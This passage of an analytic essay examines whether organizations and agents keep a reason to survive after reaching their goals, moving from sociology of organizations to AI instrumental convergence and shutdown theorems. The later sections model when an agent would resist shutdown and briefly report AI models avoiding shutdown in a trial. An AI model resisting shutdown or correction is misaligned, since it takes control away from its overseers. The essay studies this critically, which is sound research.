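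The people who ran these groups stayed in public life. Samuel Adams, who started Boston's Committee of Correspondence in 1772, was in the Continental Congress two years later. Several leaders of the anti-Prohibition association helped found the American Liberty League in 1934 to oppose Roosevelt's New Deal. Evan Wolfson, the founder of Freedom to Marry, went on to teach law and advise marriage campaigns in other countries.

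Some of the rich men who had funded the old association also funded the Liberty League, so one could call the League a case of goal succession under a new name. But it would be a mistake to treat the two as the same organization.

It had a new purpose. Its founders had to persuade donors and members to join for that purpose, and nobody kept the old organization open to give it something to do.

Supporters of both modern campaigns could tell exactly when they had won, because an outside body would announce it by ratifying an amendment or handing down a judgment. An organization that exists to improve public health never gets such an announcement, so we can't ask what it would do after one.

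### Why famous survivors mislead

Suppose 1,000 campaigns complete their missions in the same year. Nine hundred close at once, and the other 100 find new goals and then close at a rate of 3 percent a year. Twenty years later, about 54 remain. Someone looking for organizations that reached their original goals will easily find these 54, because they still have offices, staff and websites, and may wrongly conclude that organizations usually outlive their purpose. Drawing a conclusion about a whole group from the members that lasted is called *survivorship bias*.

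Lewis suspected that people believe older agencies are especially durable partly because they remember the ones that still exist. Few people remember the Grain Futures Administration, the U.S. Shipping Board or the U.S. Railroad Administration, which ran the country's railways during the First World War and returned them to their owners in 1920.

The bias could also run the other way, because a campaign that closes after winning makes a good news story. Freedom to Marry is now well known partly because it closed. Leaders' announcements are also an unreliable guide to whether a mission is complete. Leaders who want to close have a reason to say they have finished, while those who want to continue can describe the same achievement as a first step. A researcher who relied on these announcements would find that organizations nearly always close when they complete their missions, because the ones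 that carried on would not have said they were done.

Overall death rates can't settle the matter either, because Premise 1 is about what share of the organizations that have reached their goals continue afterward. Let *m* be the share of agency-years in which an agency completes its mission, *c* the chance that it closes in such a year, and *u* the chance that it closes in any other year. The overall death rate is then *mc* + (1 − *m*)*u*.

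In Lewis's data the overall annual hazard of closure is 3.8 percent, but he did not record how often agencies completed their missions (*m*) or how often they closed when they did (*c*). If *m* were 1 percent, there would have been about 65 completed missions. The hazard in other years would then be about 2.9 percent if all of those agencies closed at once, and about 3.9 percent if none did. Both rates are ordinary for an American agency, so his 251 closures are compatible either with agencies always closing when they finish or with their never doing so.

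### The nearest thing to a measurement

None of these counts follows organizations from the date they completed their missions, though the New Deal study comes closest. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen classified eight of their 63 organizations as relief organizations, which the government had set up to deal with the poverty and unemployment of the Depression. They reasoned that such an organization could lose its reason for existing once it completed this mission, even if no law set a date for it to close.

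The eight relief organizations lasted 8.1 years on average, and the other 55 lasted 31.3 years. At first the relief organizations were less likely to close than the others, but after just under five years they became more likely to close. The researchers attribute this to the worst of the hardship having passed. The dates are consistent with that explanation, since an organization founded between 1933 and 1936 that lasted eight years would have closed between 1941 and 1944, when war production was putting the unemployed back to work.

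Relief organizations may have ended early partly because they were easy to abolish. Eight of the 63 organizations were created by executive or departmental order rather than by law, and those eight lasted only 8.5 years on average. The rise in relief organizations' risk of ending over time was still significant when the researchers controlled for how each organization began, but with only eight such cases it is hard to separate one cause from another.

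A Democratic president and Congress closed 83 percent of the New Deal organizations that ended. This is weak evidence that the organizations had finished their work, even though Democrats had created them and had no obvious wish to punish them. Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress until 1947, and more than half of the 63 organizations lasted no longer than 12 years, so often nobody else could have closed them. If the war ended mass unemployment, the relief organizations may also have lost their purpose without achieving it.

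Lewis's data contain another rough stand-in for finished work, a marker for agencies that the government designed to be temporary. One was the Resolution Trust Corporation, which disposed of the assets of failed savings institutions. His estimates imply that a temporary agency had about 3.7 times the termination hazard of an otherwise similar permanent one. This is consistent with agencies that have a limited job tending to close after doing it. However, a temporary agency can also close on schedule with its job unfinished, and Lewis did not distinguish the two cases.

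Researchers have tended to leave out the organizations that would best show whether organizations end when their work is done. Carpenter and Lewis removed temporary agencies before studying how the risk of termination changes with an agency's age. Boin, Kofman and colleagues excluded commissions for bicentennials and other celebrations, and commissions that settle claims against foreign governments. These exclusions make sense for research on permanent agencies, but they remove cases where the end of the work is easy to date. An anniversary commission completes its mission on a known day, and a claims commission does so when it decides its last claim.

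A study of premise 1 could start with them. The researcher would have to date each completion from evidence other than the organization's own announcements, before looking up whether the organization survived. The researcher could then count how many closed, merged, took up new work, or continued to exist formally without new work, and compare them with organizations of the same age that still had work to do. Charities would need a separate count, because a commission's members usually can't decide to keep it open, as O'Connor and his colleagues could with their charity.

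## What makes an organization work for its own survival

Closure rates show how long organizations last, but premise 2 is about why. Sociologists and political scientists have proposed at least eight causes, and only those that work through the pursuit of goals can support the premise. If a charity stays open because its director needs the salary, its goal has little to do with its survival, since the director might fight just as hard to keep a shop open.

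### Leaders with posts to lose

In *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels described how officials come to have something to protect. He studied Europe's socialist parties and trade unions, especially the German Social Democratic Party (SPD). These groups were a hard test for a theory of self-serving leaders because their members believed in equality and tried to enforce it. Some early English unions chose their delegates by lot or in rotation. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and he could not negotiate over wages until every member had signed an authorization.

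These controls broke down as the organizations grew. The work came to require legal knowledge, public speaking and administrative skill, so members handed it to full-time officials, who became hard to replace because of what they learned on the job. Michels thought this need for skilled leaders was the main cause of rule by a few, and that the leaders' wish to protect their own interests added to it. In some German towns, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, which he compared to mutual insurance.

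Paid posts in the SPD were worth protecting. In the party's early days, local agents kept their ordinary jobs and the party paid them little or nothing. Later, party work became a career, and from 1906 a school in Berlin trained people for it. Of the 141 students Michels accounts for, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as they finished the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Those who went back tended to resent the party for educating them and then sending them back to the workshop.

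Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." That claim is about who rules an organization, and doesn't by itself explain why the organization works to survive. Leaders who live off a party have reason to avoid anything that might destroy it, including the revolution it was meant to bring about. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the SPD had been a means to revolution but became an end in itself for its small elite. But a leader who protects the party for the sake of his salary still treats it as a means, though to his own ends instead of the party's.

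Michels's evidence also comes from parties that had not reached their goal. If he was right, their leaders' caution made them less likely ever to reach it, so we can learn little from these parties about what officials do after a mission is complete.

John Tsouderos followed ten voluntary associations over time. Banton and Sills report that membership began to fall first and income later, while spending, property and the number of administrative employees kept rising slowly. Staff looking after themselves as members left could explain this pattern, but so could older associations having more buildings and records to manage. Ten associations are too few to separate the two explanations.

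Michels presented his conclusion as a law, and his critics mostly disputed that it was one. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner replied that whatever tends to undermine democracy in an organization is just as likely to undermine authoritarian rule. He thought there could be no iron law of oligarchy without an iron law of democracy. Michels himself conceded that members who can't do without leaders can at least replace them.

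Reinhard Bendix objected in 1947 that a ruling clique can't deliberately keep an organization from succeeding while everyone else agrees on what success is and how to achieve it. Officials get their way, he argued, when members disagree about both. On this view, the leaders of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment would have had trouble keeping it open after repeal even if they had wanted to, because every member knew it had won.

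Seymour Martin Lipset looked for an exception to the iron law and found one in the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union. *Union Democracy* (1956), which he wrote with Martin Trow and James Coleman, traces the union's democratic habits partly to the small gap in pay and status between its officers and working printers. An officer who lost an election could return to his trade without losing much. Lipset still thought that most unions could not meet the conditions for democracy most of the time. He also thought that even a dictatorial union protects its workers better than no union does, unless an employer or the state controls it. So an organization that lasts because its officers want their jobs may still do useful work.

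The example of the printers' union suggests that officials have little reason to keep an organization going if their posts are unpaid or they can do as well elsewhere. Evan Wolfson, for example, could close Freedom to Marry and go on to teach law.

### Loyalty to the rules and to the group

Officials may also cling to the means because they have come to believe in them. Robert K. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explains how this happens in a bureaucracy:

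1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials who respond reliably and are strictly devoted to its regulations.
2. This devotion turns the regulations into absolutes, which officials no longer judge by the purposes behind them.
3. Officials then adapt badly to special conditions that the authors of the rules did not clearly foresee.
4. As a result, the same features that make the bureaucracy efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

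The decisive change comes at the second step, when officials start to pursue an instrumental goal as a final one. Merton writes that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value", though he puts the phrase in quotation marks and may have borrowed it.

Officials go too far in their devotion to rules partly because the bureaucracy deliberately demands more devotion than it needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Pensions, rising salaries and promotion by seniority then reward officials who never break a rule. Merton thought it too easy to blame vested interests alone, because officials also take pride in their craft and resent changes imposed by others. He noted that even pickpockets enjoy mastering a difficult pocket despite the risk.

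His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau decided that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, even though he went on an American expedition in a ship flying the American flag. The bureau wouldn't treat Byrd's base as American soil because that would have meant ruling on an international question.

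The example illustrates the process well, but it is about rules, and none of the four steps involves survival. An official who regarded the rules as sacred would close the office on 30 June if the rules required it. Merton supplies part of the missing explanation for survival when he describes the solidarity of officials who expect to spend their careers together. When an incoming politician threatens their position, they may withhold information or send him more documents than he can sign.

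Goal displacement can also have nothing to do with an organization's survival. Researchers at the Western Electric Company's Hawthorne Works, who began their studies in 1927, found that informal groups of workers set their own norms for output. Banton and Sills cite such groups as a source of goal displacement because the groups' norms can be lower than management wants. The workers had replaced the company's goal with their own, which did nothing to keep the company in business.

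Merton's process fits the March of Dimes poorly because it makes officials rigid, and a rigid staff would have struggled to move from polio to birth defects. Peter Blau studied two government agencies and found that they did not necessarily become rigid once they had achieved their goals or events had made those goals irrelevant. They moved on to new ones. Other critics of the pessimists accepted that goal displacement happens but pointed out that the new goals may be better than the old.

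Members can also develop a different kind of loyalty, to the organization as a whole. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick contrasted an organization, which is an expendable tool for doing a job, with an institution, which its members value beyond what the job requires. An organization becomes an institution over time, as people make friends at work, build their reputations there and start to think of themselves as belonging. Selznick's test was whether the members would readily give up the organization for a better tool. The arthritis chapters that voted against merging with O'Connor's foundation were apparently unwilling to do so.

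For members like these, the organization's survival is a final goal, or close to one. Nobody has to be paid to feel this way, and the feeling can outlast the original purpose. It can also work against survival, because people become attached to the organization as they know it. This seems to have been true of the volunteers who left the March of Dimes after its mission changed. An organization whose staff stay for only a year should inspire less of this loyalty. However, the evidence for Selznick's account consists mostly of case studies, in which it is hard to distinguish affection for an institution from attachment to a job there.

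### Giving contributors a reason to stay

An organization depends on people who give it time or money, and they need a reason to keep giving. The political scientists Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson (1961) sorted these reasons into three kinds in *Incentive Systems*. Material incentives are things with a money value, such as wages. Solidary incentives come from taking part with others, and include friendship, fun and status. Purposive incentives come from the satisfaction of working toward the organization's stated goal.

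Success removes the purposive incentives. Someone who sends dimes to cure polio has no reason to send more once there is a vaccine, but someone who enjoys the fundraising dances may still come. Leaders who want to keep their contributors must then either give them a new purpose or rely on pay and companionship. This would explain what Blau called "a strain toward finding new objectives".

The Townsend Organization offered its members companionship through recreation, and the March of Dimes adopted a new purpose. Both still lost support, so leaders who felt the strain Blau described could not always relieve it.

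Clark and Wilson assume that an organization "seeks to persist". They need some such assumption to predict how executives will hand out incentives, and it may be sensible for that purpose. But premise 2 is that organizations acquire this kind of goal, so anyone who cites Clark and Wilson to support it is treating an assumption as a result. Their theory explains how leaders who want to keep an organization going can do so, but not why they want to.

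While an organization still has work to do, it needs to survive to do it. A foundation can't run a nationwide vaccine trial without volunteers, so anyone who wants the trial done has reason to keep them. The same holds for a temperance society or a bridge committee. Of the causes that sociologists propose, this one is closest to instrumental convergence, because it applies to organizations with very different final goals. It stops being a reason to keep the volunteers when the work is done, unless the leaders have something else they want them to do.

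### Skills, buildings and friends

An organization pursuing a goal accumulates trained staff, donor lists, laboratories and money, all of which are useful for other goals too. The American Red Cross put its spare capacity to new uses after the world wars, and O'Connor did not want his foundation's experience to go to waste.

The Indian National Congress, a larger example, campaigned for independence from Britain, which India gained in 1947. The day before his death in January 1948, Gandhi drafted a proposal to disband it as a political machine and turn it into a body that would serve India's villages. Its leaders kept it as a party, and Banton and Sills describe it as increasingly conservative afterward. Its national network of branches was as useful for winning elections as it had been for opposing the British. The network was also useful to politicians who wanted office, so it is unclear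 from this case how much the party's survival was due to the value of the network and how much to the ambitions of the people who ran it.

If an organization's assets can be reused, that is a reason to keep the assets, but not always the organization. A closing charity can give its money to another charity, and its staff can move to other employers, as the staff of the Canadas' old departments did in 1867. The case for keeping an organization whole depends on its parts being worth more together, as a national office and thousands of local chapters might be, and on someone having a goal wider than the original one. If O'Connor had cared only about polio, a good network for fighting other diseases would have been of no use to him once polio was under control.

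People outside an organization may also want it to continue. Clients want its services, suppliers want its contracts, and legislators want the jobs it brings to their districts. Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined how organizations gain such support. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency set up to develop the Tennessee River region, handed parts of its agricultural programme to established local organizations. These organizations gained a say in TVA policy and used it to turn the agency away from some of its major goals. Selznick used the term co-optation for bringing outsiders into an organization's policymaking to head off threats to its stability or existence.

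The TVA's allies protected it, but it gave up part of its mission to win their support. Survival therefore conflicted with loyalty to the original goal, as it did in the SPD.

Allies can protect an organization only if they have power. In Lewis's data, an agency was much more likely to close after its allies in government lost an election. Polio patients had the strongest interest in the March of Dimes's old work, but they could not stop O'Connor from ending their aid.

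### Survival that nobody has to want

Some organizations last because closing them takes a decision that nobody makes. A law that sets up an agency usually stays in force until another law repeals it, and legislators would rather spend their time on something else. The few New Deal agencies created by order rather than by law were short-lived, which fits this explanation because a later order could undo them. But officials may have used orders mainly for short-term tasks, which would also explain why those agencies didn't last.

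The history of American military bases is better evidence. For about a decade before 1988, members of Congress protected nearly all the major bases in their districts. Congress then let an independent commission draw up a list of closures that would go ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. The bases' defenders had the same interests as before, but they could no longer save a base just by blocking its closure. They now needed a majority to reject the list, and many bases closed.

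Unlike an agency, a charity that lives on small gifts closes unless thousands of people give again next year, which is why O'Connor had to work so hard. An endowed foundation is closer to an agency, since its investments will pay the staff whether or not anyone still cares about the cause.

Selection can also produce durable organizations without anyone aiming for durability. Suppose that 1,000 organizations open in the same year. Half have a 10 percent chance of closing each year, perhaps because they rent their offices and depend on one donor, and the other half have a 2 percent chance. After 30 years, about 21 of the fragile ones remain (500 × 0.9^30) and about 273 of the sturdy ones (500 × 0.98^30), so the sturdy ones have grown from half of the population to 93 percent of it.

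The average hazard falls from 6 percent in the first year to about 2.6 percent after thirty years, even though no organization in this example changed or learned anything. Someone who saw only the averages might think that organizations get better at surviving as they age. Carpenter and Lewis explained the falling hazard of older agencies by what politicians learn about them, but a mixture of sturdy and fragile agencies could also explain some of the decline.

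In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that customers, investors and governments prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. An organization achieves this by doing things the same way each day, which makes it hard to change. Selection therefore favours organizations that resist change. Changing a core feature raises the risk of death, at least for a time, and the first core feature on their list is the organization's stated goals.

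Hannan and Freeman's theory fits poorly with the view that goal succession is a survival instinct. On their theory, the March of Dimes took one of the most dangerous steps open to it when it changed its mission, and its ten years of falling income are what they would have expected. If the theory is right, an organization that changes its mission successfully was either lucky or had no safe choice left.

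Herbert Kaufman, who had counted the agencies of 1923, gave luck an even larger role. In *Time, Chance, and Organizations* (1985), he argued that an organization's surroundings change too unpredictably for its leaders to deserve much credit when it survives. In his view, the organizations that last mostly happened to suit conditions that nobody foresaw.

Selection requires that the sturdy organizations in the example differ from the others, and the difference could be a rich endowment, a protective statute or a staff determined to keep their jobs. Selection therefore doesn't rule out a wish to survive, but it makes the survival of old organizations poor evidence for one. Selection has little effect where conditions are so easy that few organizations close, or so erratic that the traits that help in one decade are a handicap in the next.

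### Goals that are hard to finish

Most of these causes work more easily when nobody can tell whether the goal has been reached. Keith Warner and Eugene Havens argued in *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals* (1968) that vague goals make goal displacement more likely. Staff pursuing a goal such as better citizenship have little idea what to do next and no way to measure their progress. They turn to what they can measure, such as membership, income and attendance, which mostly shows how the organization itself is doing.

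The YMCA fits this pattern, since nobody can finish improving the condition of young men. Sills listed an emphasis on buildings among the results of its later changes. A committee can count gymnasiums much more easily than it can measure improvement in young men. Still, the YMCA may have built gymnasiums because young men wanted them.

A vague goal also creates the disagreement among members that Bendix thought officials needed. If members can't agree whether the work is done, a small group that wants to continue is more likely to prevail.

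Members of an organization can honestly disagree about what its goal includes, and it may continue because some sincerely hold a broader view. In May 1865, with the constitutional amendment against slavery on its way to ratification, William Lloyd Garrison proposed that the American Anti-Slavery Society dissolve. Wendell Phillips and his allies replied that former slaves would not be secure until they could vote. They won, and the society carried on. Phillips's broader goal still had a clear end point, and the society disbanded in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race.

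### How much comes from pursuing a goal

Imagining an organization whose members had no interests except its goal helps show how the eight causes bear on premise 2. They would want no salary or status, feel no attachment to colleagues or routines, and serve no clients who could lobby for them. The table shows what would remain of each cause.

| Cause | Who or what carries it | What would be left if only the goal mattered |
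|---|---|---|
| Pay and status | Leaders and staff | Nothing |
| Loyalty to rules | Career officials | Little; the goal explains the rules, but habit and careers explain the devotion to them |
| Valuing the organization for itself | Long-serving members | Nothing |
| Incentives for contributors | Leaders who need help | A reason to keep contributors until the work is done |
| Reusable assets | Leaders with wider aims | A reason to continue, if the goal is wider than the original task |
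| Clients and allies | Outsiders who benefit | Nothing |
| Continuing by default | Laws and endowments | All of it, since nobody needs to want anything |
| Selection | Differences in closure rates | Most of it, for the same reason |

Most of the causes work through people who have their own interests. Default and selection can operate even if nobody wants the organization to survive. Only the need for contributors and the value of reusable assets give someone a reason to keep the organization going that comes simply from pursuing a goal, and that reason lasts only while there is still something to achieve.

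A defender of premise 2 could answer that employees pursue goals too. A director who keeps a charity open for the salary is using the charity's survival to serve a goal. This is true, but the director is preserving the charity because it is useful to the director, as a carpenter looks after a saw, and that does not give the charity a goal of preserving itself.

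## Whether a goal already reached gives a reason to survive

A goal gives an agent a stronger or weaker reason to survive depending on whether the agent has already reached it, whether anyone else would reach it, and what must be given up for the agent to survive.

A short formula combines these. Count reaching the goal as worth 1 and missing it as worth 0, and let *q* be the probability that the agent has already reached it. If it hasn't, *r* is the probability that the goal comes about with the agent still running, and *s* is the probability that it comes about without the agent. An agent that continues has a total chance of success of *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*, and one that stops has *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. The difference, less the cost *c* of staying on, is the value of continuing:

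(1 − *q*)(*r* − *s*) − *c*

The formula assumes that nothing can undo the goal once the agent has reached it.

| Situation | *q* | *r* | *s* | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably unfinished, nobody likely to take over | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Almost certainly finished, nobody likely to take over | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Almost certainly finished, capable replacement | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.0005 |

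An agent in the middle of a task, with nobody to take over, has a strong reason to survive. That reason is 70 times weaker if the agent is nearly certain it has finished, and a further 14 times weaker if there is also a capable replacement. If staying on carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent should continue in the first case and stop in the other two.

A replacement also matters before the work is done. With *q* at 0.3 and a replacement that would succeed 75 percent of the time, continuing is worth 0.035. If the replacement would succeed 95 percent of the time, continuing is worth −0.105, and an agent that cared only about the goal would step aside. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) mentions a trial in which AI models stopped avoiding shutdown once researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them, though clearer instructions had the same effect.

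The sign of the formula also determines what an agent would do about its own off switch. Thorstad explains a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can stop people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. He proves that the agent will prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown. So an agent that is certain it has reached its goal would switch itself off if running had any downside for it, and would have no preference if running had none.

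This result assumes that helping with a goal means raising the probability of reaching it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need some account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the alarming conclusions. On the probabilistic account, nothing can promote a goal that the agent has certainly reached. Fourie reaches a similar conclusion through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, the necessity of whatever an end requires. For example, a saw has to be made of iron if it is to cut wood, but that requirement ends once there is no more wood to cut.

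### An agent that keeps checking

Real agents are rarely certain that they have finished. Bostrom describes an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it tests them because it may have miscounted or one may not meet the specification, then tests them again in case the first test was faulty. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep testing and gathering resources for more tests as long as nothing else it could do would serve its goal better.

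Suppose the agent starts with a 1 percent doubt, and each successful test removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. With *r* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.1 for each round, the first test is worth 0.007, the second about 0.0007 and the third about 0.00007. If each round carries a penalty of 0.0005, the agent runs two tests and stops. With no penalty, it never stops, because the value of the next test never reaches zero.

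The cost to an agent can be exactly zero even though computers use electricity. As Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a cost is something you don't want, and an agent that wants only paperclips doesn't mind running up a bill. The electricity matters to such an agent only if it could have gone toward making paperclips.

If the agent had any second goal that continuing to run would harm, even a slight preference for saving power, it would have a reason to stop. In the examples where nobody is likely to take over, a penalty for running anywhere between 0.007 and 0.49 would make the agent work while the job is probably unfinished and quit when it is almost certainly done. A higher penalty would make it quit too early. But a second goal can also give the agent a new reason to survive. If it wants staplers as well as paperclips, finishing the paperclips leaves it free to start on the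 staplers.

An agent's doubt can also shrink when someone it trusts says the job is done. If this raises *q* from 0.9 to 0.99, the value of continuing falls from 0.07 to 0.007. Thorstad makes a broader argument of this kind against reading too much into Thornley's theorem. A request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on may do harm, and the agent might also care about doing what people ask. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to.

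Bostrom's example therefore shows that an agent can still have a reason to survive after reaching its goal. But that reason is to check the work it has already done. Doubts about its paperclips would never lead the agent to adopt a new goal, such as making staplers.

### Goals with no finishing point

Some goals can't be completed, however certain the agent is. An *achievement goal* is to bring something about, such as painting a wall blue. A *maintenance goal* is to keep something the way it is, such as keeping the wall blue through years of rain and graffiti. A fire brigade still has a purpose after it puts out a fire because its goal is to keep protecting people from fires.

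For a maintenance goal, *q* drops out of the formula and the same calculation applies each day. Suppose a lighthouse lamp works on 99 percent of nights with a keeper and on 60 percent without one. Before costs, the keeper adds an expected 0.39 of a working night each night, as much on the thousandth night as on the first. An agent whose only goal was to keep the lamp lit would therefore have a lasting instrumental reason to survive. A good replacement would weaken that reason, since an automatic lamp that works on 98 percent of nights would cut the keeper's value to 0.01.

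Like maintenance goals, goals of getting as much of something as possible have no end. Bostrom's example of calculating endless digits of pi is one such goal. This is partly why survival looks so useful in these examples.

A small change in wording can turn an achievement goal into a maintenance goal. An agent told to "make 32 paperclips" is finished once it has made them, but an agent told to "see to it that there are 32 paperclips" may have to guard them forever. The polio foundation's goal is similarly ambiguous. It had achieved its goal of developing a vaccine by April 1955, but keeping children free of polio means vaccinating every new generation. Someone who read the mission as maintenance could argue that it was never complete. However, doctors and health departments could give the vaccine, so *s* was high. This reading would also justify a permanent vaccination charity, not one for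 birth defects.

### What the convergence thesis covers

In his work on the instrumental convergence thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. In one example, he supposes that her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay the milk.

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that having something would help an agent reach its goals, and that pursuing it would be rational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail. Similarly, the formula gives the value of staying on, but an agent deciding whether to resist shutdown also has to consider whether resistance would work. If it works half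 the time, the mid-task value of 0.49 falls to 0.245, before counting any other downsides of resisting. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

Gallow assigns Sia's desires at random. As he explained to a critic, when any plan in which she preserves herself is compared with any other plan, her desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is because every set of desires that favours the first plan has a mirror image, with likes and dislikes exchanged, that favours the second by the same amount.

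This result is weaker than it sounds, because Sia could still be likely to prefer a plan that requires her to keep running if most of her plans do. Suppose she has ten plans, nine of which require her to be running next week, and her desires are equally likely to favour any of the ten. Each of the nine has only an even chance of beating the plan in which she shuts down, but there is a 90 percent chance that her favourite plan is one of the nine. Gallow's finding that rationality favours acts that leave more choices for later also suggests this, though he warns that it isn't the same as a bias toward survival.

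Tarsney compares whole sets of options and reaches a result more favourable to survival. A surviving agent could still do nothing, as a destroyed agent must, so, with a little idealization, it keeps every prospect that destruction would offer and usually gains others. Survival is then never worse than destruction for an agent that maximizes its expected success, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival.

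Extra options never leave an agent worse off, but they are worth nothing to one that has certainly and permanently reached its only goal, because it has already succeeded whatever happens next. Such an agent is in nearly the same position as one that values every outcome equally, which Tarsney leaves out because it has, in effect, no final goals. His argument about great power has a similar exception. He thinks near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless the drawbacks were very large or their prospects without it were already very good. An agent that has almost certainly reached its goal has prospects about as good as they can be.

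How much an agent wants a particular kind of power also depends on how many outcomes would satisfy it. In one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent that likes nine of them is certain to succeed if it rules out the bad one, and has a 92 percent chance if it makes a good one more likely. An agent that likes only one has an 11 percent chance if it rules out a bad outcome, and a 25 percent chance if it makes the good one more likely. An organization that has nearly finished its work is like the first agent. It has little left to gain, and any power it wants is for guarding against a few bad outcomes, such as the return of the disease.

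Random goals may also be a poor guide to AI systems, because people train these systems for particular purposes. Thorstad raises this objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training. Under that assumption, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes might be as likely to steal an albino garden snake as to leave it alone. Thorstad replies that current systems learn what theft is, so they can usually recognize it in new cases.

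In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends the case for self-preservation without relying on random goals. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating until some date, shutdown before then makes success less likely, whatever goals other agents have. An agent in mid-task is the strong case in the formula. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of an agent's incentive but not its size, and so doesn't predict what the agent will do. The argument also gives the agent no reason to operate after that date.

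### Changing the goal in order to survive

Gallow found a bias toward the instrumental goal of keeping one's desires, but none toward that of staying alive. The March of Dimes did the opposite when it changed its goal and stayed open.

If the foundation's leaders had cared only about ending polio, they would never have had a reason to look for a new goal so that the foundation could survive. In 1954, when the vaccine was still unproven, taking up another disease would have meant spending less on polio. If forced to choose between becoming an arthritis charity and closing, with their money going to another polio charity, they would have closed. Later, while some doubt remained that polio was gone for good, they might have kept a small office open to watch for new cases, as Bostrom's agent keeps testing its paperclips. If they had become certain, neither closing nor changing would have affected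 polio, so they would have had no preference.

| What the leaders want for its own sake | While polio is unfinished | Once polio is certainly finished |
|---|---|---|
| An end to polio | Keep working on polio, and close sooner than abandon it | No preference between closing and changing |
| The foundation's survival | Keep working on polio while it brings in support, and plan a successor | Find a new goal |
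| Better public health | Work on polio while that does the most good | Take up the next most useful work, or close if others would do it as well |

O'Connor began planning for a successor to polio in 1951, and in 1960 he ended aid to polio patients while new cases were still occurring every year. This fits the top row badly and either of the other rows reasonably well. The case is therefore weak evidence for instrumental convergence, which could explain it only if the leaders had a wider goal than polio. It is better evidence for goal displacement, which, as Merton described it, happens to people in organizations and does not follow from the logic of pursuing a goal.

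A defender could reply that changing a goal is sometimes the best way to achieve it. In Gallow's example, Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right one makes her want only to push the left one again. If she protected her present goal, she would never push the left button, so she does better by letting her goals change.

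The foundation's new programme could have served its old mission in this way, because a charity with several causes might have raised more for polio patients than one whose only cause donors thought was finished. But O'Connor did not keep his promise to continue aid to those patients, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goal

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals, which would remove the conflict. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by dropping a goal, because before dropping it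 the agent hasn't yet failed to take the means to it, and afterward the goal is no longer its own.

A critic simplified one of the paper's examples to show what is wrong with this. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. According to Southan and colleagues, she is not irrational on the first day, when she paints, or on the second, when she no longer wants to. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and knowingly gives up something she needs to finish it.

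Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the means it will lack is the goal itself, because the agent will then never fail at a goal it still has. The critic replies that the irrationality lies in neglecting the means to a goal the agent has now, whether or not it still has that goal when it fails.

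The critic's position seems stronger for any agent that judges the future by its present goal. Suppose two actions both produce ten paperclips today, but one also turns the agent into a baker. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime will avoid that action, because a baker will make no paperclips tomorrow. Only an agent that counts just today's paperclips would be indifferent.

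Southan denies that the argument is limited to such short-sighted agents. An agent could foresee that it will fail to achieve its present goal and judge that the failure won't matter once it no longer has that goal. Another critic doubted that something an agent would drop so easily counts as a goal. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons. Southan claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid dropping them, without predicting what any agent will do.

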